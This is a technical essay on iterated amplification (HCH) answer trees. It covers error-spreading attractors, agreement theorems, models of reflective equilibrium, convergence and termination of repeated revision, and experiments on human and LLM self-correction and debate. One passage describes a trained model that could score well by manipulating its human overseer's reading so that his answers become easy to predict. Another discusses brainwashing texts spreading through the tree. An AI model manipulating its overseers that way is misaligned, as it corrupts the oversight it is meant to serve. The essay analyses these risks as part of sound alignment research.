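A mild habit can matter more than a powerful text, as a simple model shows. Suppose answers pass up a chain of overseers. An overseer introduces the habit with probability b after reading an answer without it, and drops the habit with probability a after reading an answer that has it. In a long chain, the probability that the top answer has the habit approaches b/(a + b). If overseers introduce a framing 2% of the time and drop it 1% of the time, it affects 18% of answers after ten levels and 63% after a hundred. If they produce a brainwashing text one time in a billion and fail to pass it on 10% of the time, it never affects more than about one answer in a hundred million.

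Some habits may also become harder to drop as they spread. If the chance of dropping a habit is 1/4 at the first level, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the habit has an even chance of lasting forever. If the chance falls more slowly, as 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on, the habit is certain to die out eventually.

Attractors may persist because of human psychology rather than good reasoning, so answers from a deep tree may be worse than answers from a shallow one. Attractors needn't involve malice, and what they spread may even be true.

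Questions can also pass habits down the tree. Before Hugh gets any replies, his first question depends only on the question he was given, so the chain of first questions comes from applying the same function repeatedly. This chain might loop. For example, Hugh might ask about malaria drugs when asked about malaria vaccines, and about vaccines when asked about drugs. A budget would end the loop, but a framing or an emotional tone could still pass all the way down a finite tree and affect the answers that come back.

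HCH has two features that could make attractors stronger. All its overseers are copies of one person, so they share the same weaknesses. They also communicate only through short messages, which hold far less than a person remembers when returning to a problem the next day.

Asking for more opinions corrects fewer errors when the overseers are identical. Suppose Hugh has a blind spot that makes him misjudge one yes-or-no question in five. If he asks nine copies of himself and takes the majority answer, he is still wrong one time in five, because all the copies make the same mistake. Nine people who made such mistakes independently would give a wrong majority answer only 2% of the time.

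If Hugh tries to escape his blind spots by asking his copies for arguments that could change his mind, the arguments that reach him will tend to be the ones his copies find easiest to believe and pass on, and attractors consist of such arguments.

### Would human researchers avoid the same attractors?

Defenders of imitation reply that human researchers also read each other's answers and write new ones. They argue that if a reliable imitation of researchers would end up in a strange attractor, the researchers would too. Critics therefore have to show that HCH differs from ordinary research in a way that matters. Its identical overseers and narrow messages may matter, as may the expectation that each overseer will return an answer, since a researcher can end the day with only a half-formed idea.

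Defenders think the tree's designers could fix much of this by including many different people and letting them talk on a forum. The designers could also let an answer be a set of working notes. For example, Hugh might ask for the most useful thoughts he could have in a million rounds of work. Each copy would then read the previous round's notes, improve them and pass them on. Reading notes takes longer than remembering one's own work, but longer rounds would leave time for it.

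The defenders' reply is a good argument that HCH need not be much worse than the people it imitates, but it doesn't show that either would reach the truth. Researchers can also run experiments, which sometimes expose a mistake they all share, but a tree cut off from the world can't.

Training a model to approximate HCH could add a further problem if developers reward the model for predicting what Hugh will write and its outputs also influence what he reads. The model can then score well by steering him towards texts that make his response easy to predict. Its predictions would be correct partly because it had made them come true. Training on more answers from real people could reduce this incentive but would be expensive.

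### Stopping the tree

A finite tree rules out a universal answer that supports itself, because the overseers at the bottom have to answer without reading anyone else's reply. A budget makes the tree finite. Another proposal is to randomly stop expanding it. If we decide separately for each question whether to stop, this works only if we stop often enough to offset the branching.

Suppose each question has a probability s of being one that Hugh must answer alone. Otherwise, he asks b sub-questions and repeats u if any of the replies is u. If p is the probability that an answer is u, a fixed point must satisfy

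p = (1 − s)(1 − (1 − p)ᵇ).

One solution is p = 0, but there is another whenever b(1 − s) is greater than 1. With ten sub-questions and a 50% chance of stopping, p can be about 50%, because Hugh answers half the questions alone and gets at least one reply of u for nearly all the others. We would need to stop at least 90% of questions to exclude this solution. A single random depth limit for the whole tree avoids the problem, because the tree is then always finite.

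A finite tree can still spread a contagious answer, u, if someone in it thinks of one. Cousin_it's tree of ten levels needed 1,111,111,111 people. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing u without having read it, and everyone who read it passed it on, u would reach the root with probability 67%. Perfect contagion is unrealistic because brainwashing texts make poor attractors, but in a large enough tree, even a very rare mistake can become likely to reach the root.

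Answers can also share an error without passing it to one another. If Hugh always forgets to allow for inflation, so does every copy of him, at every level of the tree. Further revision won't help, because each copy that revisits an answer makes the same mistake. The tree reaches its only consistent state, but that state is wrong.

### Two coins

Overseers who reason perfectly can also fail to use information they have between them. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coins, and we ask both whether the coins match. Each says the probability is 50%. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, because it would have been 50% whichever way the other's coin had landed. They agree and never revise, although their observations combined would determine the answer.

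Repeated exchange of probabilities guarantees agreement under certain conditions. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior beliefs and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that two people can reach this state by taking turns to state a probability, each revising their own after hearing the other's. If they have the same priors and each can distinguish only finitely many situations, they will eventually agree, but not necessarily on the probability they would have reached by pooling their information.

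In an example of the conversation, someone draws card 1 from nine cards numbered 1 to 9 and asks whether it is a 3 or a 4. Overseer A knows only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Overseer B knows whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8, or is 9.

| Speaker | Probability | What the other overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | The card is not 7, 8 or 9 |
| B | 1/2 | The card is in 1–4 |
| A | 1/3 | The card is not 4 |
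| B | 1/3 | Nothing new |

A's second answer is the same as the first, but it still gives B new information. If the card had been 4, A would have been certain after hearing B's answer, so B can now rule out 4. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that, for any number n, there is a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree at the next.

This guarantee depends on the overseers remembering the conversation. In an answer tree that shows only the latest answers, B sees 1/3 and writes 1/2, while A sees 1/2 and writes 1/3. When A repeats 1/3, the display doesn't change, so B has no reason to look again. The tree is consistent, but B's answer of 1/2 is wrong given what the two of them know. A record of every visit, including those that changed nothing, would let B complete the reasoning.

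Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also show that cases like the two coins are rare. With probability 1, the conversation leads to the pooled answer in a single step. For example, if both coins land heads 51% of the time, someone who sees heads puts the chance of a match at 51%, and someone who sees tails puts it at 49%, so each can infer the other's coin. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* makes the same point with dice. Two people who each roll a fair die learn nothing from each other's probability that the dice match. If the dice are slightly loaded so that every face has a different probability, each person can work out the other's roll from that figure.

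However, this result gives little reassurance about real overseers. If the people with the biased coins round to the nearest 5%, they both say 50% again. Even if they give exact figures, each has to work out from the other's answer what the other saw. The review points out that people will often fail at this and recommends sharing observations and analysis instead. In the coin example, saying "my coin shows heads" would have settled the question at once.

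People who share only their probabilities may also be unable to tell whether they are relying on the same evidence. In another of the review's examples, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice, and two people each see one flip without knowing which flip the other saw. If both see heads, each says there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. After hearing each other's figure, they correctly raise theirs to 94%, because they may have seen different flips. That is a reasonable compromise, but they would never have reached it by pooling what they knew. If they had said which flip they saw, the answer would have been 90% for the same flip and 98.8% for different flips.

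An outside observer can't necessarily judge the overseers' reasoning from their answers alone. In *Rational dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) say that any finite conversation, "no matter how crazy it sounds", is rational in some context. To check a series of revisions, an organiser therefore needs to know what each overseer had seen.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have long debated a similar process called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. Nelson Goodman, whom Freivogel (2023) quotes in *Virtuously Circular*, acknowledged that this looks circular but called the circle "a virtuous one". Freivogel asks whether consistency and mutual support are enough to justify a set of beliefs, and the same question applies to a settled answer tree.

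Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model. A person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles. A fixed list of arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The theory must be consistent. The commitments may contain hidden contradictions, but never a sentence together with its negation. The model scores each combination of theory and commitments by

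Z = w₁ × account + w₂ × systematicity + w₃ × faithfulness,

where the weights add up to 1.

Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds a penalty of 1, and each implication on which the person has no view adds 0.3. The model divides the total penalty by the number of sentences (counting a sentence and its negation as one), squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness is lower when the person drops or reverses initial commitments, but adding new ones does not lower it.

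The person first chooses the theory that scores highest with the current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with that theory, and keeps alternating. They change a choice only if another scores higher. Every change therefore raises the score, so the process must stop, as in the proof based on counting disagreements between neighbours. We can think of the model as a tree with two nodes, one for the theory and one for the commitments, whose overseers take turns trying to maximise the same score.

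One of Beisbart and colleagues' examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. The person starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. The steps follow, with scores calculated from the model's formulas.

| Step | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
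| 1 | Adopt 2 and 3 as the theory | 0.970 |
| 2 | Accept 2, and reject 1 and 4 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Remove 3 from the theory | 0.991 |
| 4 | Stop accepting 3 | 0.992 |

No combination has a higher score than the final one. But at the first step, a theory made up of sentences 1 and 7 would have scored just as well, and the model chose between the two theories at random. The other choice leads to a final state that accepts 1, 3, 4 and 5 and rejects 2 and 6, also with a score of 0.992. The two final states disagree about sentences 1, 2, 4 and 6, so at least one of them contains false sentences, but their equal scores give no reason to prefer either.

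If two people start with these opposing sets of commitments, each can adopt a matching theory, score a perfect 1 and never change their mind. More generally, Beisbart and colleagues prove that for every combination with the highest possible score, there is a starting point from which the process ends at that combination. Faithfulness ties people to their initial beliefs, which may be false, rather than to independent evidence.

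### How often is the equilibrium the best one available?

The process can also stop at a combination that doesn't have the highest score. Each step changes either the theory or the commitments, so it can miss an improvement that requires changing both at once. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of initial commitments with the seven sentences, and 95% of the fixed points had the highest possible score. In another 500 runs, based on their four worked examples, they varied the weights instead, and 88% did. Among these best-scoring fixed points, 75% in the first set of runs and 65% in the second had a theory that implied all the commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium.

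Later simulations on a wider range of problems were less favourable. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compared the original model with three variants, using 576,000 combinations of models, arguments, starting commitments and weights. Two of the variants could change the person's attitude to only one sentence per step, and two used unsquared penalties. The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports how many fixed points had the highest possible score, and how many of the best-scoring combinations the process could reach.

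| Changes allowed per step | Penalties | Fixed points with the best score | Best-scoring combinations reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Squared (original model) | 76% | 49% |
| Any number | Not squared | 73% | 33% |
| One | Squared | 33% | 27% |
| One | Not squared | 45% | 14% |

A second way of counting the fixed points gives similar figures, except that the 45% rises to 54%.

The variants that change one sentence at a time are more relevant to answer trees, since Ought wants each worker to be responsible for one small change. These variants can miss an improvement that requires two changes at once, for instance when an argument has two premises. According to the report's *Summary*, their fixed points also had the best score less often as the number of sentences grew, although the study covered only six to nine sentences and their negations. One reconstruction of a philosophical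 article on the trolley problem has 25 sentences, so a person would have to compare about 850 billion possibilities to choose the best commitments in a single step. Larger problems therefore require smaller steps, but Freivogel and Cacean caution that their results don't show how well smaller steps would work on them.

Consistency was easier to achieve than the best score. Freivogel and Cacean found a satisfactorily high share of consistent results in all four models. For the two models without squaring, they proved that if faithfulness outweighs account, the final commitments include every initial one. Under those conditions, a person who starts with a false commitment will keep it, however badly it fits the theory.

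Other simulations of the original model tested whether people with different starting points end up agreeing. They used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two sets of initial commitments for each. In 2,444 cases, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, but only 27% of these pairs reached the same one. Revision did reduce conflict among pairs that could reach full equilibria, raising the share with compatible commitments from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. But when the researchers tried every possible starting point on 30 sets of arguments, they found that for every sentence, some full equilibrium accepted it and another rejected it.

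Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which people consider one case at a time. When a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, they can ignore the intuition, postpone the decision, change the principle or allow more exceptions to it. Everyone eventually reaches an equilibrium, but people tend to reach different ones. People with the same intuitions, starting principles and ways of resolving conflicts differ less, but they can still diverge.

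Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that when real communities agree, it is probably because their members influence one another. If so, agreement among overseers who have read each other's answers is weaker evidence of truth than the same agreement among overseers who worked separately.

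## How many revisions does it take, and how can one tell that the tree has settled?

If revision is a contraction with factor c, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − c). The size of the latest changes then puts an upper bound on the tree's distance from its consistent state. Without a contraction, revision can take exponentially long, and even determining whether a consistent state exists can be hard.

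### Counting rounds

After k rounds, the error is at most cᵏ times its initial size, so cutting it a hundredfold takes at most ln 100/ln(1/c) rounds, rounded up. The last column of the table gives the largest possible error when the next round would change the answers by 1.

| c | Rounds to cut the error a hundredfold | Largest error when the next change is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
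| 0.9 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 100 |

A round may also take a long time. Suppose that a revision takes one day and a message takes four days to arrive. If overseers wait for fresh answers before revising, a round takes five days, and 44 rounds take 220. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *Convergence Rate and Termination of Asynchronous Iterative Algorithms*, show that overseers can save much of this time by revising while they wait, provided they depend mainly on their own earlier answers. Suppose the error in a new answer is at most the larger of 0.9 times the error in the overseer's own previous answer and β times the largest error in the other answers. If β is at most 0.9⁵, or 0.59, the error shrinks by 10% every day, so 44 days are enough. If β is also 0.9, the guarantee is no better than when everyone waits. These figures assume that overseers send out their answers daily. If they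 send them only every five days, β must be at most 0.39 for the error to shrink as fast.

### How far away is the consistent state?

An organiser can't measure the error directly without knowing the consistent state, but can see the changes. Let Δ be the distance between the present state x and the next one, F(x). Since F(x) is at most c · d(x, x\*) from the consistent state x\*, going from x to x\* by way of F(x) gives

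d(x, x\*) ≤ Δ + c · d(x, x\*), and therefore d(x, x\*) ≤ Δ/(1 − c).

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) also gives a lower limit on the error, Δ/(1 + c). At c = 0.99, a change of 1 therefore means an error between about 0.5 and 100. The error is near 100 if the answers approach the consistent state from one side, and near 0.5 if they alternate between sides. In the cost tree, the total approaches from one side. From 39 it would next move by 2.7, and 2.7/0.7 is 3.86, exactly the distance from 39 to 42.86.

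The bound depends on c, and estimating c from successive changes can make the bound far too small. The estimate works for the cost tree, where successive changes in the total are 9, 2.7 and 0.81, so an organiser could correctly guess that c is 0.3. But suppose a tree has two separate parts. One starts with an error of 100 that shrinks by a factor of 0.3 each round, and the other starts with an error of 10 that shrinks by a factor of 0.99. For six rounds the largest change is always in the first part, and each is 0.3 times the one before. The sixth is 0.17, which suggests a remaining error below 0.1, but the second part is still off by 9.4.

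Rounding can hide slow progress. If c is 0.99 and overseers round to whole numbers, the tree can stop up to 50 away from the unrounded consistent state, because overseers don't record changes smaller than 0.5.

### When nobody has anything to change

Suppose the root's overseer in the cost tree has just raised the total from 30 to 39, but the new total hasn't reached the children. Labour stands at 16 and materials at 23, both correct for a total of 30. If the organiser now asks all three overseers whether they want to change anything, they all say no. When the new total reaches the children, labour rises to 17.8.

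Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis count a process as finished only when no update would change anything and no message is in transit. Under their rules, every overseer sends each neighbour at least one message, and after that sends another only when it has a change to announce. Messages arrive in the order they were sent. Once the answers stop changing, the messages stop too, and the last one from each neighbour is up to date.

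A method that Dijkstra and Scholten published in 1980 can detect when the tree has settled. Every message requires an acknowledgement. An idle overseer who receives a message starts work, but doesn't acknowledge it until there is nothing left to revise and every message the overseer sent has been acknowledged. Overseers who are already at work acknowledge further messages at once. If the organiser starts the process with a message to everyone, the tree has settled once everyone has acknowledged it.

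With exact arithmetic, the cost tree never finishes in this sense. Overseers could ignore any change smaller than a threshold ε to make it finish, but Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that this can turn a process that converges into one that never stops. In a version of their example with ε = 1, overseer 2 halves their answer at each visit. Overseer 1 reverses the sign of their answer while overseer 2's answer is at least 0.5, and otherwise writes 0. Without the threshold, both answers go to 0. With it, if overseer 2's answer is 0.8, it stays there because halving it would change it by only 0.4. If overseer 1 started from 3, their answer then switches between 3 and −3 forever.

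The threshold is safe if the remaining overseers would still converge no matter which answers we froze, or at what values. Suppose that some overseers kept changing their answers forever while the others eventually stopped. The stopped answers would act as frozen ones, so the rest would converge and their changes would shrink towards zero. But the threshold rules out changes smaller than ε, so every overseer must eventually stop.

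A contraction with factor c in a weighted maximum norm meets this condition, because freezing an answer never moves two states further apart. When such a tree stops, each overseer would change their answer by less than ε, so the error is below ε/(1 − c). With c = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the error is less than 1.

### Worst cases for yes-or-no answers

Twenty overseers can need more than a million rounds to settle. Suppose they all revise at once, and each changes their answer when everyone before them in the list says yes, unless all the answers are already yes. If yes is 1 and no is 0, their answers form a binary number, with the first overseer's answer as the last digit, and each round adds 1 to it. Starting from all noes, they take 1,048,575 rounds to reach the only consistent state, or about two years at one round a minute.

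Deciding whether a consistent state exists can also be hard, since the problem is NP-complete when branches share questions. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of yes or no for each variable meets a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C".

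We can turn any such list into a network of overseers. For each variable, two overseers copy each other, so both values are stable. For each condition, an overseer checks whether it holds, and one more checks whether they all hold. Finally, we add a pair in which one overseer copies the other, and the other contradicts the first unless all the conditions hold, in which case it answers yes. This pair has a consistent state only when all the conditions hold, so the network has one exactly when some choice of values meets every condition.

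The difficulty comes from variables that appear in several conditions. The problem is easy on an actual tree where each node has only a few neighbours. Each link has four possible pairs of answers, so we can start at the leaves, list which pairs are compatible with a consistent branch below, and combine the lists on the way up to the root.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that satisfiability with three variables per condition needs exponential time. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. Some method therefore takes time that grows no faster than 1.01ⁿ for n variables, another no faster than 1.001ⁿ, and so on. This is a weaker result than a polynomial-time method.

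Networks with symmetric influence always have a consistent state, but finding one can be hard. Polynomial local search (PLS) is the class of problems where the goal is to find a state that no small step improves, and a computer can quickly check for an improving step. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that the problem for symmetric threshold networks is PLS-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class. Some of these networks need exponentially many revisions from certain starting states, regardless of the order in which the overseers revise. This can't happen with equal weights, since each change removes at least one disagreement. But if the weights are as large as 2ⁿ, the weighted count of disagreements can start above 2ⁿ and fall by only 1 at a time.

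### Faster methods for contractions

Repeated revision finds the consistent state of a contraction slowly when c is close to 1. Suppose the only unknown is a total between 0 and 100, and the organiser shows the overseers a total of 50. If they respond with a lower figure, the consistent total is below 50, and if they respond with a higher one, it is above. Seven such questions, each halving the remaining range, narrow it to less than 1, however close c is to 1. Reducing the error by the same factor through repeated revision could take hundreds of rounds at c = 0.99.

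With several unknowns, the direction of one response no longer rules out half the possibilities. Computer scientists measure a search by its number of queries, each of which shows the overseers a complete state and collects all their responses. Chen (2024), in *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries*, gave the first method for the maximum norm that needs only polynomially many queries. For n answers between 0 and 1, the number of queries is proportional to n² log(1/ε), where ε is the largest change that one more round may make. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) report in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* that a later method needs only n log(1/ε) queries, up to a constant factor. Neither query count depends on c.

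The computation needed to choose the next state to show used to grow exponentially with n, but researchers reduced it greatly during 2026. For a fixed number of answers, the running time was a power of log(1/ε), and in February *Quadratic Speedup for Computing Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) lowered the exponent from n to n/2, rounded up. In April, *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (2026) reduced the exponent to roughly √n, apart from logarithmic factors. In October, Soleymani and Farina reduced it to about (log n)². Their method keeps a box that contains the consistent state and repeatedly shortens each side by an eighth. Thirty-five such steps make each side about a hundred times shorter, whatever c is. Most of the computation is finding which end of each side is safe to cut off.

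Soleymani and Farina described the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm as a central open problem. A lemma in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives one, with a running time polynomial in the number of answers and the number of binary digits of accuracy. It adapts a method for linear programming that OpenAI released in November 2026. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts the linear programming result as the solution of one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The lemma also covers c = 1, by first multiplying every response by a number slightly below 1, which amounts to anchoring all the answers weakly to zero.

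The result also bears on CLS, or continuous local search, the class of problems of finding a point where a continuous map stops lowering a continuous score. Finding a contraction's fixed point is one such problem, with the distance between x and F(x) as the score, and it helped motivate the definition of the class. In February, Chen and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether this problem was hard for any of the classes researchers had studied. The November lemma implies that, in the maximum norm, the problem can't be among the hardest in CLS unless every problem in CLS has a polynomial-time method.

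For an answer tree, the number of queries matters more than the computing time, because each query takes up every overseer's time. But these methods need an organiser who sees the whole tree and asks overseers to respond to displays that nobody wrote. Mistakes may also do more harm than in ordinary revision, where their effect fades. When the organiser is halving the range for a total, one wrong response can discard the half that contains the right figure.

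### Tests an organiser could run

An organiser can measure the influence matrix by changing one displayed answer at a time and seeing how far the neighbours' new answers move. A tree of n nodes has 2(n − 1) influences between parents and children, plus up to n more if overseers respond to their own old answers. If the overseers are linear and ρ(|A|) is below 1, the tree will converge under any schedule.

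This test needs many responses when an overseer's estimates vary. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and the organiser changes the display by 10, the influence estimated from a single comparison has a standard deviation of 0.71. Reducing that to 0.1 takes 50 responses to each display. The test also covers only the states the organiser tries. The two nonlinear overseers who cycled forever from (√10, 0) would look safe at all four states they visit, because their influence matrix has a spectral radius of zero at each one.

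If overseers exchange probabilities, the test can also show whether they react too strongly. *Message Error Analysis of Loopy Belief Propagation for the Sum-Product Algorithm* (Shi, Schonfeld and Tuninetti, 2010) cites a limit on how much of an error in the incoming messages can pass into the next one. For two questions whose answers agree 75% of the time, incoming odds that are four times too high can raise the outgoing odds by a factor of at most 1.96. An overseer who changes the odds by more than this is reacting more strongly than the 75% agreement justifies.

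Restarting the tree from different answers can reveal several consistent states, such as the totals of 42 and 43 in the rounded cost tree, but it can easily miss states that few starting points lead to. If 10% of starting points lead to another state, 20 random restarts miss it 12% of the time. If only 1% do, even 300 restarts miss it 5% of the time. Even if every run gives the same answer, that answer may be wrong, because the overseers have the same blind spots in every run.

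If no overseer ever responds to a higher display with a lower answer, two restarts can be enough, one from the lowest possible start and one from the highest. As in the cost tree, every other run on the same schedule stays between these two, so if they meet, every run reaches the same state.

Changing the schedule can show whether the result depends on who goes first, as it did for overseers who averaged their estimates. Random reordering may miss the schedules that cause trouble, so an organiser should also try extreme ones, such as making one overseer wait until the rest have settled. That would reveal the problem in the tree with cheaper materials, which diverges when the materials overseer is slow. No finite number of trials covers every schedule, so passing them is weaker evidence than a proof that ρ(|A|) is below 1.

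### Revising the largest change first

An organiser can also use the size of the pending changes to decide which node to revise next. Elidan, McGraw and Koller (2012) proposed this for belief propagation in *Residual Belief Propagation*. A node's residual is the amount its answer would change if its overseer revised it now, |fᵢ(x) − xᵢ|. Residual scheduling always revises the node with the largest residual.

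For linear overseers with ρ(|A|) below 1, always revising the node with the largest residual converges. In suitable units, every column of |A| adds up to at most some c below 1. Revising a node with a residual of size r removes r from the total residual and adds back at most cr, so the total falls by at least (1 − c)r. Choosing the largest residual therefore gives the largest guaranteed fall. With n nodes, the largest residual is at least 1/n of the total, so each revision shrinks the total by a fraction of at least (1 − c)/n. The total falls much faster when a few nodes account for most of it.

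The reported gains are for belief propagation. Shi and colleagues write that the method significantly reduces convergence time. *Relaxed Scheduling for Scalable Belief Propagation* (2020) describes a line of research arguing that one-at-a-time schedules tend to converge more reliably and with fewer updates than simultaneous revision. *Message Scheduling for Performant, Many-Core Belief Propagation* (2019) reports that a parallel version speeds up in proportion to the number of processor cores. But some models still fail to converge, according to *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation*, which describes a variant that adds random noise when it detects oscillation.

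Residual scheduling can also be slower than a simple order. Suppose the tree with cheaper materials starts with a total of 40, labour at 29 and materials at 20. Revising the root, then both children, then the root again brings the total to 49.9 in four revisions. Residual scheduling takes eleven, because it revises labour and then the root before materials can offset the rise, which sends the total to 54.4. It then alternates between the root and materials. A variant called weight decay, which lowers a message's priority each time it is updated, might reduce this repetition.

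A bigger obstacle in an answer tree is that the organiser can't know a residual without asking the overseer for the new answer, which is most of the work of revising. Shi and colleagues mention a later method that estimates residuals instead and converges even faster. An organiser could do the same by multiplying each neighbour's change since the last visit by its measured influence. If the total has risen by 9, the estimates are 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for labour and 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 for materials, so the organiser revisits labour first. But the estimate is always zero for a node whose neighbours haven't changed, so this method, like visiting only stale workspaces, needs an occasional full loop to catch arithmetic mistakes.

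## What happened when people and language models revised answers repeatedly?

In experiments, repeated revision has sometimes settled on an answer, sometimes cycled between answers and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. None of the experiments below repeatedly revised parent and child answers in response to each other across a full answer tree, so each tests only part of the theory.

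### Ought's trials with people

Ought ran two kinds of trial with people some months after its May 2018 talk. In the first, called Relay, participants took turns on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Each worked for 10 minutes in a shared document and a code editor, and then the next continued from the notes and code. In total, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, four of which were solved.

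The average problem got only seven turns, or 70 minutes of work, which is too little to show whether the revisions would have settled. Some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles alone either, so the failures may not be due to splitting up the work. But participants did introduce bugs, and those who inherited code from strangers found it hard to be confident that it was sound. Writing tests for parts of the solution seemed to help. In the theory's terms, a test is independent evidence because its result doesn't depend on what earlier workers believed.

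The second kind of trial, Mosaic, did use trees. Groups of 7 to 10 people met for seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In most sessions, each person had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

Mosaic did not test Ought's conjecture about looping over all the workspaces. Its scheduler kept two people from working on the same workspace at once and had people resolve sub-questions before parent questions. In this bottom-up order, the answers always settle if each depends only on those below it. Ought described both kinds of trial as exploratory and drew no firm conclusion about whether factored cognition works.

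### One model revising its own answer

The simplest case of repeated revision is a single node that depends on its own previous answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested eight language models on eight sets of questions. After the first answer, they asked each question five more times, each time showing the model only its latest answer.

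Suppose that in each round the model keeps a right answer with probability K and corrects a wrong one with probability C. If a share p of the answers is right before a round, the share after it is Kp + C(1 − p). Accuracy therefore approaches C/(1 − K + C), and each round multiplies its distance from that limit by K − C. This is the same calculation as for habits that spread up a chain of overseers, with correctness treated as the habit.

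For example, if K is 0.9 and C is 0.3, accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 60%, 66% and 69.6% in the first three rounds, and approaches 75%. If it starts at 90%, it falls towards the same 75%. Yang and colleagues measured K and C in one round, and the curves calculated from those values closely matched accuracy over all five rounds. When they varied the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. When they used a perfect checker to protect right answers, which makes K 1, accuracy rose towards 100%.

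Accuracy thus behaves like a contraction with factor K − C, but individual answers may keep changing. At 75% accuracy in the example, 7.5% of all answers go from right to wrong in each round and another 7.5% go from wrong to right. These changes cancel out, so overall accuracy stays the same even though revision has not finished.

The study has some limits. The models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, are now old, and none received outside feedback during ordinary self-correction. The theory also treats K and C as constant across rounds.

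Wording can cycle even when the substance stays much the same. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous version. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one run, GPT-4o-mini called a Senate procedure a "safeguard" in the seventh version, a "protection" in the eighth and a "safeguard" again in the ninth.

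Wang and colleagues scored this pattern by counting the edits needed to turn each version into the one two rounds earlier. A perfect two-round cycle scores 1. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. Versions two rounds apart were more alike than neighbouring ones, so the scores were not high simply because the texts had stopped changing.

The cycle persisted even when the researchers switched at random between four prompts, alternated between four models or raised the temperature. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Similar cycles appeared when models repeatedly polished a text or translated it back and forth. When the researchers gave the model the last two versions and required a new one that differed from both, the cycle lengthened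 to three rounds.

The instruction to paraphrase helps explain the cycle. Each paraphrase has to differ from the current text, so no text can be a fixed point, and the previous version is an easy choice because it has the same meaning. Overseers who contradict each other produce two-cycles for a similar reason. An overseer in an answer tree may pass, leaving the answer unchanged, so repeated paraphrasing closely resembles revision in an answer tree only when the overseer's instructions reward rewording. A rule that treats paraphrases as equal would count such a cycle as settled.

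### Does debate improve on a vote?

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's responses and revise their answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with a vote on the first answers, using five copies of one model and seven sets of questions. In the version shown here, all the copies revised at the same time after seeing every response from the previous round, and a final vote decided the group's answer.

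| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds of debate | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On average, the vote did better than debate, and longer debates did worse. Debate did better on some sets. For example, after five rounds of debate, Qwen2.5-7B answered 80.5% of professional medicine questions correctly, compared with 79.4% for the vote.

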